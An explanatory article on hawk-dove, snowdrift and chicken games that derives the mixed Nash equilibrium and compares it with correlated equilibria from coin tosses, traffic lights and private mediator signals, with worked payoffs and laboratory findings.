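# Correlated equilibria in hawk-dove, snowdrift and chicken, and how they differ from the mixed Nash equilibrium

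## The hawk-dove game and its mixed Nash equilibrium

Hawk-dove is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each player chooses between an aggressive action, hawk, and a yielding one, dove. A hawk does very well against a dove, but when two hawks meet, both get the worst result in the game. Economists and political scientists usually call it chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves first. Researchers on cooperation often call it snowdrift. Biologists have used hawk-dove since the 1970s to study fights over food, mates and territory.

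When nothing distinguishes the two players, the standard solution is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each randomises independently between hawk and dove, so sometimes both play hawk. A signal that both players see, such as a coin toss, can prevent these clashes, and how much it helps depends on how well the players do without it. When neither player gains by ignoring the signal, game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium.

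### One encounter, three stories

Mule deer bucks competing for a doe could badly wound each other with their antlers. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wrote in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that the bucks fight hard but push antler against antler, and that a buck holds off when its opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Male snakes of many species likewise wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists mostly explained such restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price treated the fight as a game to find out whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

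Their computer model had five strategies, including Hawk, an all-out fighter, and Mouse, which retreated as soon as its opponent turned dangerous. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, reduced the five strategies to two. A hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning is worth V and an injury reduces the payoff by C, with C greater than V. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each wins half the time, so each expects V/2. Two hawks fight until one is injured, and each expects (V − C)/2.

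Four letters cover this contest and its relatives. Each entry is the payoff to the player whose action stands at the left.

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | P | T |
| Dove | S | R |

Call any symmetric game with two players, two actions and T > R > S > P a *game of conflict*.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift that blocks the road. If either shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Shovelling costs c, which is less than b, and the drivers split the cost if both shovel. The dove shovels and the hawk stays in the car. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) treats this as the same game as hawk-dove and chicken, and the payoffs do fall in the same order. In chicken, the hawk drives straight on and the dove swerves. *Correlated Equilibria, Good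 and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports a laboratory version with payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0, which will serve as the example game.

| Game | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | V | V/2 | 0 | (V − C)/2 |
| Snowdrift | b | b − c/2 | b − c | 0 |
| Example game (chicken) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Hawk-dove and snowdrift can both become the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the order of their payoffs. If V exceeds C, a hawk that meets another hawk has a positive expected payoff, so P exceeds S and hawk is the better action whatever the opponent does. In snowdrift, not digging is likewise always better when b < c < 2b, because digging alone then costs more than getting home is worth. Since each player has one action that is always best, the players have nothing left to coordinate.

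In hawk-dove and snowdrift, R lies exactly halfway between T and S, so two doves collect the same total as a hawk and a dove. That total is V in hawk-dove and 2b − c in snowdrift. But in the example game, two doves collect 14, while a hawk and a dove collect 12. Mutual yielding is therefore worth aiming for in the example game for more than avoiding a crash.

### Two equilibria and no way to choose

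A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own. Nash developed the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) for players who act "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

In a game of conflict, the two pairs of actions with one hawk and one dove are Nash equilibria. Hawk is the better action against a dove because T > R, and dove is the better action against a hawk because S > P. In the example game, a hawk who switched to dove would drop from 9 to 7, and a dove who switched to hawk would drop from 3 to 0. The other two pairs are not equilibria, since either of two hawks could gain 3 by switching and either of two doves could gain 2.

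The players' difficulty is deciding who plays hawk. Two identical strangers are in the same position and know the same things, so any reasoning that leads one to play hawk leads the other to do the same. Any rule that names a single action therefore produces two hawks or two doves. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, illustrates this with witnesses to a crime, each of whom wants the police to know but would rather somebody else called. A norm that the oldest witness calls can last if the witnesses differ, but if they are aware of no differences among themselves, "there is no way for them to coordinate".

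Nash proved that every finite game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, in which players in the same position use the same strategy. In hawk-dove, the best response to hawk is dove and the best response to dove is hawk, so the players must randomize between the two actions in a symmetric equilibrium.

### Deriving the mixture

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, which in this game comes down to one number, the probability of playing hawk. Suppose the opponent plays hawk with probability q. Then:

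- hawk earns qP + (1 − q)T;
- dove earns qS + (1 − q)R.

Subtracting one from the other, hawk's advantage is (1 − q)(T − R) − q(S − P). The part with T − R is what a hawk gains by meeting doves, and the part with S − P is what it loses by meeting hawks. The advantage shrinks steadily as q rises and reaches zero at a single value:

h = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

A player's best reply is hawk if the opponent plays hawk with probability below h, and dove if that probability is above h. At exactly h, both actions and every mixture of them give the same expected payoff. When both players play hawk with probability h, neither can gain by switching, so this is the mixed Nash equilibrium. It is the only symmetric equilibrium of the game.

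In hawk-dove the formula reduces to V/C, so fighting becomes more common as the prize becomes more valuable relative to the injury. In snowdrift it gives c/(2b − c), so the share of doves is 1 − c/(2b − c), as Doebeli and Hauert report. The formula also applies to the 1973 simulation, where a Hawk averaged 80 against a Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk, while a Mouse averaged 29 against another Mouse and 19.5 against a Hawk. These payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P, so a population of only Hawks and Mice would settle at about 57% Hawks.

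In the example game, T − R is 2 and S − P is 3, so h = 2/5. A hawk earns 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. A dove earns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7, which is also 5.4. Two players who could rely on each other to play dove would get 7 each.

### Where the collisions come from

Because the players choose independently, both play hawk with probability h², where h is each player's probability of playing hawk. When h = 2/5, both play hawk in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, exactly one does in 48%, and both play dove in 36%.

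The two players both play hawk in 16% of meetings because each does so with probability 2/5 and they randomise independently. If something tied their choices together, each could still play hawk 40% of the time without the two ever colliding. One would be the lone hawk in 40% of meetings, the other in another 40%, and both would play dove in the remaining 20%.

Making collisions worse reduces how often they happen but can't eliminate them, since h stays above zero for any finite P. In the example game, lowering P from 0 to −15 reduces h to 1/10 and collisions to 1% of meetings, and it raises each player's payoff from 5.4 to 6.6. The payoff rises because in equilibrium everyone earns what a dove earns, R − h(R − S), and a dove never takes part in a collision but benefits from meeting fewer hawks. In a similar exercise by Osborne, drivers approaching a crossing learn to feel guilty if they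 fail to stop, and everyone ends up better off. In the example game, subtracting one point for guilt from both of hawk's payoffs lowers h to 1/5 and raises each player's payoff to 6.2, with the guilt already counted.

### Who does the mixing?

The value h can describe either an individual who plays hawk with probability 0.4 or a population in which 40% of members always play hawk and 60% always play dove. In the second case, chance only determines who meets whom. Osborne treats the two as equivalent because a player faces a hawk with the same probability in both. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, finds the same equilibrium whether individuals have fixed actions or fixed probabilities of choosing each action. Maynard Smith and Parker treat the two readings as different genetic possibilities, either a population of identical animals whose behaviour varies from fight to fight or a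 population of different genotypes in stable proportions.

Nash had already described the population interpretation in his 1950 doctoral thesis, though hardly anyone knew it. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he published it nowhere else. In this "mass-action" interpretation, participants need not reason well or even know the structure of the game. They learn from experience which actions work best, and they are matched at random. Nash multiplied the probabilities here too, because he assumed that individuals in different positions do not collaborate.

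The predicted share of doves assumes that animals meet at random, and it can change a lot if they don't. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, considers animals that play only against their neighbours on a large network. Suppose each animal has three neighbours, and when one dies, its neighbours compete to fill its place, with fitter neighbours more likely to succeed. When V/C is 0.8, Cassese's formula then gives 80% doves, compared with 20% under random meeting.

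### Why the mixture is stable

Biologists need more than an equilibrium, because new variants keep turning up in a population. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, for this purpose: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

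- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that J does worse against the common strategy; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well against the common strategy but loses ground when J meets J.

Neither hawk nor dove is evolutionarily stable on its own, because each can invade a population of the other. A dove among hawks earns S, which is more than the P that hawks earn against each other, and a hawk among doves earns T, which is more than the R that doves earn against each other.

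Against the mixture h, every strategy earns the same, so stability turns on what happens when an invader becomes common enough to meet its own kind. Let the invader play hawk with probability j. In meetings with the invader, the mixture out-earns it by

(h − j)² × ((T − R) + (S − P))

which is positive for any j other than h. Take the example game. Against an invader that always plays hawk, the mixture earns 1.8, and the invader earns 0 against itself. Against one that always plays dove, the mixture earns 7.8 and the invader 7. An excess of hawks makes dove the more profitable action, an excess of doves makes hawk more profitable, and the population drifts back to h from either side.

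All of this holds for invaders that behave the same way in every fight. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the mixture is no longer an ESS once animals can see some difference between themselves and their opponents and play hawk or dove accordingly.

### The missing reason to mix

A player who meets a stranger once has no positive reason to mix in the proportions the mixed equilibrium requires. If the opponent plays hawk with probability 2/5, then always playing hawk, always playing dove and any mixture of the two all earn 5.4. As Osborne points out, a genuine mixture is never the unique best reply to anything. Yet the equilibrium depends on the player choosing hawk with probability exactly 2/5, because if the player were known to favour hawk even slightly more, the opponent's best reply would be to always play dove.

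John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Reinhard Selten, thought this made such equilibria "potentially unstable". He responded by letting payoffs fluctuate at random, an approach he summarised at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. Suppose each driver's taste for driving straight on varies a little from day to day, and only that driver knows today's value. Each driver then almost always has a definite preference and acts on it, playing hawk on bold days and dove on the others. To the other driver, these choices look like flips of a coin weighted 2 to 3. Harsanyi showed that almost all Nash equilibria can be interpreted as definite choices in a game with slightly fluctuating payoffs.

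The population reading gives a different answer, since selection or experience corrects the proportions of hawks and doves without anyone aiming at them. People show some signs of this. When Duffy and Feltovich had subjects play the example game repeatedly against changing opponents, with no advice on what to do, the mixed equilibrium described their behaviour fairly well.

Under either answer, the players in the example game still collide, both playing hawk, in 16% of meetings, because one driver's bold days are unrelated to the other's and chance decides which animals meet.

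## A coin toss that both players see

In the example game, players who mix independently collide in 16% of meetings and get 5.4 each on average. They could instead both watch a fair coin toss. On heads, player 1 plays hawk and player 2 plays dove, and on tails they swap. They never collide, and each player gets 9 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 6.

The plan works only if the loser of the toss goes along with it. Suppose the coin lands heads. Player 2 expects player 1 to play hawk, so player 2 would get 3 from dove and 0 from hawk. Player 1 expects player 2 to play dove, so player 1 would get 9 from hawk and 7 from dove. Neither wants to change after seeing the coin, so nobody has to enforce the plan. Duffy and Feltovich point out that both outcomes of the toss are strict Nash equilibria, so a player who deviated alone would do worse.

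After the toss, one player has won and the other has lost, so they are no longer in the same position and have a reason to act differently. Any difference that both players can see, such as which of them arrived first, could have the same effect.

### Traffic lights

A traffic light is an everyday device of this kind. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, describe two cars approaching a crossing at night. Each driver would like the other to stop, and they can't easily discuss it. A traffic light that is equally likely to favour either car solves the problem. The driver facing red expects the other to keep going and so prefers to stop.

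*Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) assigns payoffs to such a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0 whatever the other does, and each driver gets −100 in a crash. (R and S are equal, so the game is a borderline game of conflict.) In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101. They crash about once in 10,000 meetings, both stop in 98% of meetings, and each has an expected payoff of 0. With a traffic light, each has an expected payoff of 1/2 and there are no crashes.

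Drivers who act independently can't reproduce the light's outcomes, whatever probabilities they choose. If each has some chance of going, both will sometimes go and crash. To rule out a crash, one of them must never go, and then they no longer take turns.

Roth adds that obeying the light is a best response "at least when roads are busy", and the payoffs determine how busy they must be. A driver at a red light who thinks a car will cross with probability q expects a payoff of 1 − 101q from going and 0 from stopping, so stopping is better only if q is above 1/101, or about 1%. On an empty road at night, the driver has nobody to coordinate with and gains by driving through.

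### Correlated equilibrium

A coin and a traffic light are both *correlation devices*, which jointly select the players' actions or signals. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over pairs of actions in which neither player, knowing only their own part of the pair, expects to gain by disobeying if the other obeys. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, trace the name to a paper by Rosenthal, also published in 1974.

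We can picture a mediator who draws a pair of actions at random from a distribution that both players know, then tells each player their own action. The coin is a *public cue* because each player can see what the other should do. A mediator who speaks to the players separately can leave each partly unsure of the other's instructions. The definition of correlated equilibrium covers both cases.

Checking whether a distribution qualifies takes only a little algebra. Let p(HD) be the probability that the mediator picks hawk for player 1 and dove for player 2, and define p(HH), p(DH) and p(DD) in the same way. Suppose player 1 hears "hawk". The mediator must have drawn HH or HD, so the probability that player 2 heard "dove" is p(HD) / (p(HH) + p(HD)). If player 2 obeys, then:

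- hawk pays (p(HH)P + p(HD)T) / (p(HH) + p(HD));
- dove pays (p(HH)S + p(HD)R) / (p(HH) + p(HD)).

The denominators cancel, and obeying is at least as good as disobeying when p(HD)T + p(HH)P ≥ p(HD)R + p(HH)S. Collecting terms gives the first *obedience condition*, and the same steps for a player who hears "dove" give the second:

- told hawk: p(HD)(T − R) ≥ p(HH)(S − P);
- told dove: p(DH)(S − P) ≥ p(DD)(T − R).

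Player 2's two conditions are the same with p(HD) and p(DH) swapped. In the example game, where T − R = 2 and S − P = 3, player 1's conditions become 2p(HD) ≥ 3p(HH) and 3p(DH) ≥ 2p(DD).

The conditions depend only on the two differences, T − R and S − P. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, use this to reduce a two-action game to a simpler one with the same correlated equilibria. Suppose each player in the example game received a bonus of 10 whenever the other played dove. T would rise to 19 and R to 17, but T − R would still be 2. The bonus depends only on what the other player does, so it doesn't change either player's incentive to obey.

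Players will not obey a coin toss if one action is always best for them. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tries a fair coin in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 6, R = 2, S = 0 and P = 1. If both players obeyed, each would expect 3, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player who loses the toss gets 0 by yielding and 1 by fighting, so S − P is negative and the second obedience condition fails. The same happens in hawk-dove when the prize V exceeds the cost of injury C.

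### Indifference and preference

The mixed Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. When both players play hawk with probability h, the four probabilities are p(HH) = h², p(HD) = p(DH) = h(1 − h) and p(DD) = (1 − h)². Put these into the obedience conditions and both reduce to a comparison between (1 − h)(T − R) and h(S − P). These are equal, since h is by definition the probability that makes them equal. Here are the numbers for the example game:

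| Player 1 hears | Condition | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 2p(HD) ≥ 3p(HH) | 0.48 = 0.48 | 1 > 0 |
| Dove | 3p(DH) ≥ 2p(DD) | 0.72 = 0.72 | 1.5 > 0 |

A player in the mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the two actions, so it is puzzling that anybody would mix them in exactly the right proportions. The coin removes this puzzle because the players no longer randomise. Each player sees the result and follows it, because following it gives a higher payoff than deviating if the other player follows it too.

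Following the coin is also still the best reply when some opponents don't follow it. A player does best to play hawk if the opponent's chance of playing hawk is below 40%, and dove if it is above 40%. The winner of the toss therefore does best to play hawk as long as fewer than 40% of losers play hawk, and the loser does best to play dove as long as fewer than 60% of winners play dove. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's chance of playing hawk is exactly 40%, so any change in it makes either hawk or dove strictly better for the opponent.

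A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. The lecture slides *Solution concepts* (2026) describe it as one that "happens to be a product distribution", meaning that the probability of each pair of actions is the product of the two players' separate probabilities. The two equilibria with one hawk and one dove are also product distributions, each with all its probability on a single pair.

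Every lottery over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, because the obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities, so any weighted average of distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. The coin toss is an equal lottery over the two equilibria with one hawk, so it is a correlated equilibrium in every game of conflict, whatever the payoffs. One could also flip a coin to choose between the original coin toss and independent mixing, which would give an expected payoff of 5.7 in the example game.

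### Must the players agree on the odds?

Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. Suppose each player assigns probabilities to everything uncertain, including the other's choice, and takes the best action given what they know. Suppose also that this is common knowledge and that both start from the same probabilities, so they disagree only because they have seen different things. Then their actions, as an outside observer would predict them, form a correlated equilibrium. Whenever a player chooses hawk, it must be the best action given their information, so averaging over all the occasions on which they choose hawk gives the obedience condition for hawk. The same reasoning gives the condition for dove.

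The most important assumption is that the players start with the same beliefs about the probabilities. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. According to Duffy and Feltovich, Gul objected in 1988 that shared beliefs are not so easy to justify and that a theory should explain how the players came to have them. One possible explanation is that a mediator announced the odds.

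Players can follow a public cue even if they disagree about its odds. Suppose they replace the coin with a race between two horses, one for each player, and the player whose horse wins plays hawk while the other plays dove. Each player thinks their own horse has a 2/3 chance of winning. Before the race, each expects 9 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7 points, but they will share only 12, so at least one of them is too optimistic. After the race, the loser still yields, because yielding gives 3 points and fighting gives 0.

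Aumann calls this a subjective correlated equilibrium and thinks it is too permissive to be very useful as a theory. He gives a zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3. In the horse race example, disagreement about the odds makes the players' forecasts of their average payoff unreliable, but it gives neither player a reason to disobey.

### When the coin pays more than mixing

The coin prevents collisions but also meetings in which both players yield, so whether the players gain overall depends on the payoffs.

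In the example game, the coin toss gives each player 6 on average, compared with 5.4 under independent mixing. Under independent mixing, 16% of meetings are between two hawks and worth 0 to each player, and 36% are between two doves and worth 7 to each. The coin replaces these with meetings between a hawk and a dove, which are worth 6 to each player on average. Each player gains 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 by avoiding the hawk-hawk meetings and loses 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 by giving up the dove-dove meetings, for a net gain of 0.6.

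Aumann's 1987 paper has another game of chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, in which the coin lowers the average payoff. Here h = 1/3, so under independent mixing collisions make up 1/9 of meetings and pairs of doves make up 4/9. The coin gives each player 4.5 on average. Replacing the collisions gains 4.5 × 1/9 = 0.5, but replacing the pairs of doves loses 1.5 × 4/9 = 0.67. Independent mixing gives each player 4⅔ on average, so both do slightly better without the coin, despite the risk of a collision.

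For the general rule, write x for T − R and y for S − P. The coin pays (T + S)/2. Mixing pays what a dove earns, R − h(R − S), where h = x/(x + y). Since T = R + x, the coin pays more when

x − (R − S) > −2x(R − S)/(x + y)

and multiplying both sides by x + y and rearranging gives

x(x + y) > (R − S)(y − x).

In the example game this reads 10 > 4, which is true. In Aumann's game it reads 3 > 4, which is false.

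In standard hawk-dove and snowdrift, the coin always gives a higher average payoff than mixing. A hawk and a dove together collect as much as two doves in those games, so the coin avoids all the fights without lowering the total that two doves would get. In symbols, T + S = 2R, so x equals R − S and the condition reduces to x + y > y − x, which holds because x is positive. In hawk-dove, each animal averages V/2 with the coin and (V/2)(1 − V/C) under mixing. A mixing population therefore loses a fraction V/C of the value of everything it fights over to injuries. If V is 80% of C, it loses 80% of that value. In snowdrift, the coin's average payoff is b − c/2, which is c²/(2(2b − c)) more than under mixing.

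The coin can lose only if two doves collect more than a hawk and a dove, and even then hawks have to be rare enough. Solving the condition for h shows that the coin pays more when

h > (2R − T − S) / (2(R − S)).

This threshold is 1/4 in the example game, where h is 0.4, and 3/8 in Aumann's game, where h is 1/3. It is always below 1/2, so the coin toss does better than the mixed equilibrium in any game of conflict where players in that equilibrium play hawk at least half the time. The table below adds three more games, from *Solution concepts*, Forges and Ray's review, and the lecture notes *Correlated equilibrium*.

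| Game | T, R, S, P | h | Coin | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example game | 9, 7, 3, 0 | 2/5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| *Solution concepts* | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Forges and Ray | 17, 14, 11, 2 | 1/4 | 14 | 13.25 |
| Aumann | 7, 6, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| *Correlated equilibrium* | 3, 2, 0, −10 | 1/11 | 1.5 | 1.82 |

The last game has by far the worst crash, and it is also where the coin does worst relative to mixing. In the mixed equilibrium, a worse crash makes both players more careful, so they both play dove more often. The coin prevents crashes, so its payoff doesn't depend on P. In the example game, mixing and the coin each give an expected payoff of 6 at P = −3. If P falls to −15, mixing gives 6.6 and the coin still gives 6.

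The size of R − S also matters, although it plays no part in the obedience conditions. The bonus of 10 for meeting a dove left every incentive unchanged, so the coin toss and the mixed equilibrium are both still equilibria. But the average payoff is now 11 with the coin and 11.4 with mixing, because players meet a dove half the time with the coin and 60% of the time without it. Players may therefore be willing to follow a signal even when they would be better off without it. A mediator who sends private signals can sometimes achieve a higher average payoff than either the coin or mixing, by keeping some of the meetings between two doves.

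### Losing the toss

The players have equal expected payoffs before a fair coin toss, but afterwards one gets 9 and the other gets 3. A loser who cares only about their own payoff will accept the 3. Many people, however, also mind being worse off than someone else.

Anbarcı and colleagues tested this on 288 people in Istanbul, mostly students. They used battle of the sexes rather than chicken, so two players who chose the same action both got nothing, even if both yielded. A computer picked one player for the larger payoff and the other for the smaller. When everyone received a recommendation, the favoured players followed theirs 87% to 94% of the time in every version. The others followed theirs 84% of the time when the payoffs were 10 and 7, but only 47% when they were 10 and 1, and 41% when they were 13 and 1. The choice these players faced resembles that of the player who loses the toss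 in chicken, since they could accept the smaller payoff or leave both players with nothing.

The paper models this with a number α for how much a person minds each point by which they fall behind. In the example game, a loser who yields is 6 points behind, so yielding is worth 3 − 6α to them. A crash leaves nobody ahead and is worth 0, so they yield if α is at most 1/2. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an estimate by Fehr and Schmidt that α is in this range for about 60% of people, which would leave 40% of losers preferring to crash. This is also the largest share of losers who can refuse to yield with hawk still a best response for a self-interested winner.

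This is probably too pessimistic. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) also used battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 9 for the favoured player and 3 for the other. Strangers who saw a public announcement of which action to take coordinated in 91% of rounds, and in 99% of the last ten. They played 60 rounds, so a player who lost one toss could expect to win others, which may have made losing easier to accept.

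Having both players promise before the toss to accept its result adds nothing in a game with two actions per player. A player who refuses to take part and always plays hawk acts differently only when the toss would have assigned them dove. They therefore gain by refusing exactly when they would gain by disobeying that instruction. The same reasoning applies to a player who always plays dove. Forges and Ray note that this equivalence holds for any number of players with two actions each, but can fail when players have more actions.

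The coin doesn't have to be fair. If player 1 wins 90% of the time, player 2 expects only 3.6, which is worse than the 5.4 from mixing. But when player 2 loses a toss, yielding still gives 3 and fighting gives 0. Thomas Schelling, whom Anbarcı and colleagues quote, made much the same point about the white line down the middle of a road, which could be a long way off centre before drivers on the narrow side gained by ignoring it.

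### Reading the coin the same way

Suppose both players see the coin, but each believes that heads makes them the hawk. On heads they both play hawk, and on tails they both yield. Each averages 3.5 in the example game, well below what they would get with no coin. To coordinate, the players need to agree on what each of them does for each result, as well as see the same coin.

Duffy, Lai and Lim tested how much an announcement's obvious meaning helps players coordinate. In one version of the experiment, the computer announced an action, X or Y, to both players. In another, it announced @ or #, symbols with no obvious link to either action. In theory both kinds of announcement work equally well, since the players need only agree on what each symbol means. But strangers coordinated in only 58% of rounds with the symbols, compared with 55% with no announcement. Some groups worked out a code,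 and one coordinated perfectly in the last ten rounds. Drivers avoid this problem at a red light because they have already learned what it means.

### Ignoring the coin

Players who understand the signal may still have no reason to use it. If player 2 ignores the coin and plays hawk 40% of the time, player 1 gains nothing by watching it. If both ignore the coin and keep mixing, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Duffy and Feltovich call this a "babbling" equilibrium. There is one for each of the game's three Nash equilibria, so the players could also ignore the coin with player 1 always playing hawk and player 2 always playing dove.

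When both players see the coin, they can play any of the original game's three Nash equilibria after heads, and any of the three after tails, which gives nine possible combinations. In three of these, the players play the same equilibrium whichever way the coin lands. In one, player 1 is the hawk on heads and player 2 is the hawk on tails, and in another these roles are reversed. In the other four, the players mix after one side of the coin and play a pure equilibrium, with one hawk and one dove, after the other.

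In the example game, players average 6 each whether they both follow the coin or both reverse it, so the payoffs give them no reason to prefer either rule. If they ignore the coin and mix, they average 5.4, and neither can do better alone because both have to start using the coin at once. In Aumann's game, players do better by ignoring the coin and mixing than by using it.

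## Private signals that do better than a coin toss

A coin toss prevents collisions, but it also prevents the players from both yielding. In Aumann's game of chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, they therefore earn less on average from a coin toss than from mixing independently. A mediator who speaks to each player separately can prevent every collision and still have both players yield some of the time.

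Correlated equilibrium was a by-product of Aumann's 1974 paper, though it became the best-known part. According to Forges and Ray, he was mainly interested in players who base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections.

### Three equally likely outcomes

Aumann applied the idea to chicken in 1987. The mediator picks hawk-dove, dove-hawk or dove-dove, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own action. Both players know the probabilities.

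Three cards, one marked "hawk" and two marked "dove", would work just as well if someone shuffled them and dealt one face down to each player. Each player gets the hawk card a third of the time, and in the remaining third neither player gets it.

A player with the hawk card knows that the other has a dove card. If the other obeys, hawk pays 7 and dove pays 6, so the player plays hawk. A player with a dove card is less sure what the other will do. One of the two cards they can't see is a hawk and one is a dove, so the other player is equally likely to have either. If the other obeys, then:

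- dove pays 2 or 6, for an average of 4;
- hawk pays 0 or 7, for an average of 3.5.

The player therefore yields. Playing hawk would gain 1 against another dove card but lose 2 against the hawk card.

Each player gets 7, 2 and 6 equally often, for an average of 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 4.5 with the coin toss. No lottery over the game's Nash equilibria can give both players 5, because their payoffs total only 9 in the equilibria with one hawk and 9⅓ in the mixed one.

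One player could still get more than 5 by always being the hawk. Aumann's original 1974 example, which Forges and Ray reproduce, rules this out by giving each player a third action. This action gives a payoff of 3 against a hawk, while yielding gives only 2, so one hawk and one dove is no longer an equilibrium. Against a dove the new action gives 0, so a player with a dove card expects only 1.5 from it and still prefers to yield. The best Nash equilibrium of the larger game gives each player 4⅔, so both players prefer the mediator's plan to every Nash equilibrium.

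### Why the recommendations must stay private

Suppose the dealer turns the cards face up. When both players have dove cards, each can see that the other is about to yield and that switching to hawk would gain 1, but if both switch, they crash. With the cards visible, the players can rely only on a plan that has them play a Nash equilibrium after every deal. Their average payoffs then come from a lottery over Nash equilibria, so they can't both average more than 4⅔.

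The players lose the benefit if even one of them sees both cards. Suppose player 1 does, and player 2 knows this. When both have dove cards, player 1 plays hawk. Player 2 still yields with a dove card, because player 1 is then certain to play hawk. Player 1 averages 5⅓ and player 2 averages 3⅔, so their total falls from 10 to 9. Tossing a coin that favours player 1 two times out of three would give the same averages.

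Telling players less never gives them a reason to disobey. In 1974 Aumann let players learn anything about the random draw, while in 1987 he had them learn only their own action. He showed that both definitions allow the same distributions over pairs of actions. If dove is a player's best choice after learning any of several details about the draw, it is still the best choice when the player knows only that one of those details holds. A mediator who only names actions can therefore reproduce the result of any device that reveals more.

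Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, work through an example of the older kind, in which nobody recommends anything. Their game of chicken has payoffs of 10, 8, 3 and 0. A device picks H, M or L with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked H, and player 2 learns only whether it picked L. Suppose player 2 plays hawk on L and dove otherwise. Player 1 has four ways to respond:

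| Player 1's rule | Average payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|
| Hawk on H, dove otherwise | 7 |
| Always hawk | 6⅔ |
| Always dove | 6⅓ |
| Dove on H, hawk otherwise | 6 |

Player 1 does best by playing hawk only on H, and the same calculation shows that player 2 does best by playing hawk only on L. Independent mixing would give each of them 6.

### The best private device

With three cards in Aumann's game, a player with a dove card averages half a point more by yielding than by playing hawk. This margin lets the dealer add a third dove card so that both players yield more often. A player with a dove card then faces the hawk card with probability 1/3, and both actions average 4⅔ points, so the player is still willing to yield. Each player's overall average rises to 5¼. With a fourth dove card, the chance of facing the hawk card would fall to 1/4. Playing hawk would then average 5¼ points and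 yielding only 5, so players with dove cards would stop yielding.

The same reasoning gives the best device that treats the players alike in any game of conflict with 2R > T + S, where two doves collect more than a hawk and a dove. The mediator should never recommend hawk to both players, since that gives the worst result and also makes players less willing to obey "hawk". Let p be the probability of each outcome with one hawk, which leaves 1 − 2p for two doves. A player who hears "hawk" then knows that the other will yield, and obeys. The obedience condition for "dove" is

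p(S − P) ≥ (1 − 2p)(T − R)

and solving it for p gives

p ≥ (T − R) / ((S − P) + 2(T − R)).

Each player's average payoff is p(T + S) + (1 − 2p)R, which equals

R − p(2R − T − S).

This falls as p rises, so the mediator should choose the smallest p at which players will obey. Forges and Ray give the same p, but their review misprints the probability of two doves as 1 − p. In Aumann's game p is 1/4 and the resulting payoff is 5¼. Amir and colleagues give this payoff, as does *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020). In the example game p is 2/7, both players yield in 3/7 of meetings, and each averages 6 3/7.

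At this value of p, a player who hears "dove" thinks the other will play hawk with probability h, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The player therefore expects the same payoff as under mixing, which is 5.4 in the example game. A player who hears "hawk" gets 9, so the average payoff is higher than under mixing. The same is true in every game of conflict, including those where the coin toss is worse than mixing.

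Hearing "dove" is also easier to accept than losing a coin toss, because the loser of the toss knows they will get 3. A player who hears "dove" from the mediator may also get 3, but has a 60% chance of 7.

Under the best device, a player who hears "dove" is indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so if even a few of the players who hear "hawk" failed to play it, those who hear "dove" would do better to play hawk. Equal thirds are safer, and in the example game they give 6⅓, only about 0.1 less than the best device. A player who hears "dove" then expects 5 from obeying and 4.5 from disobeying. If everyone who hears "dove" obeys, playing dove remains the better choice as long as fewer than 20% of players who hear "hawk" disobey. Players will obey equal thirds only in games where S − P is at least T − R, which means h is at most 1/2.

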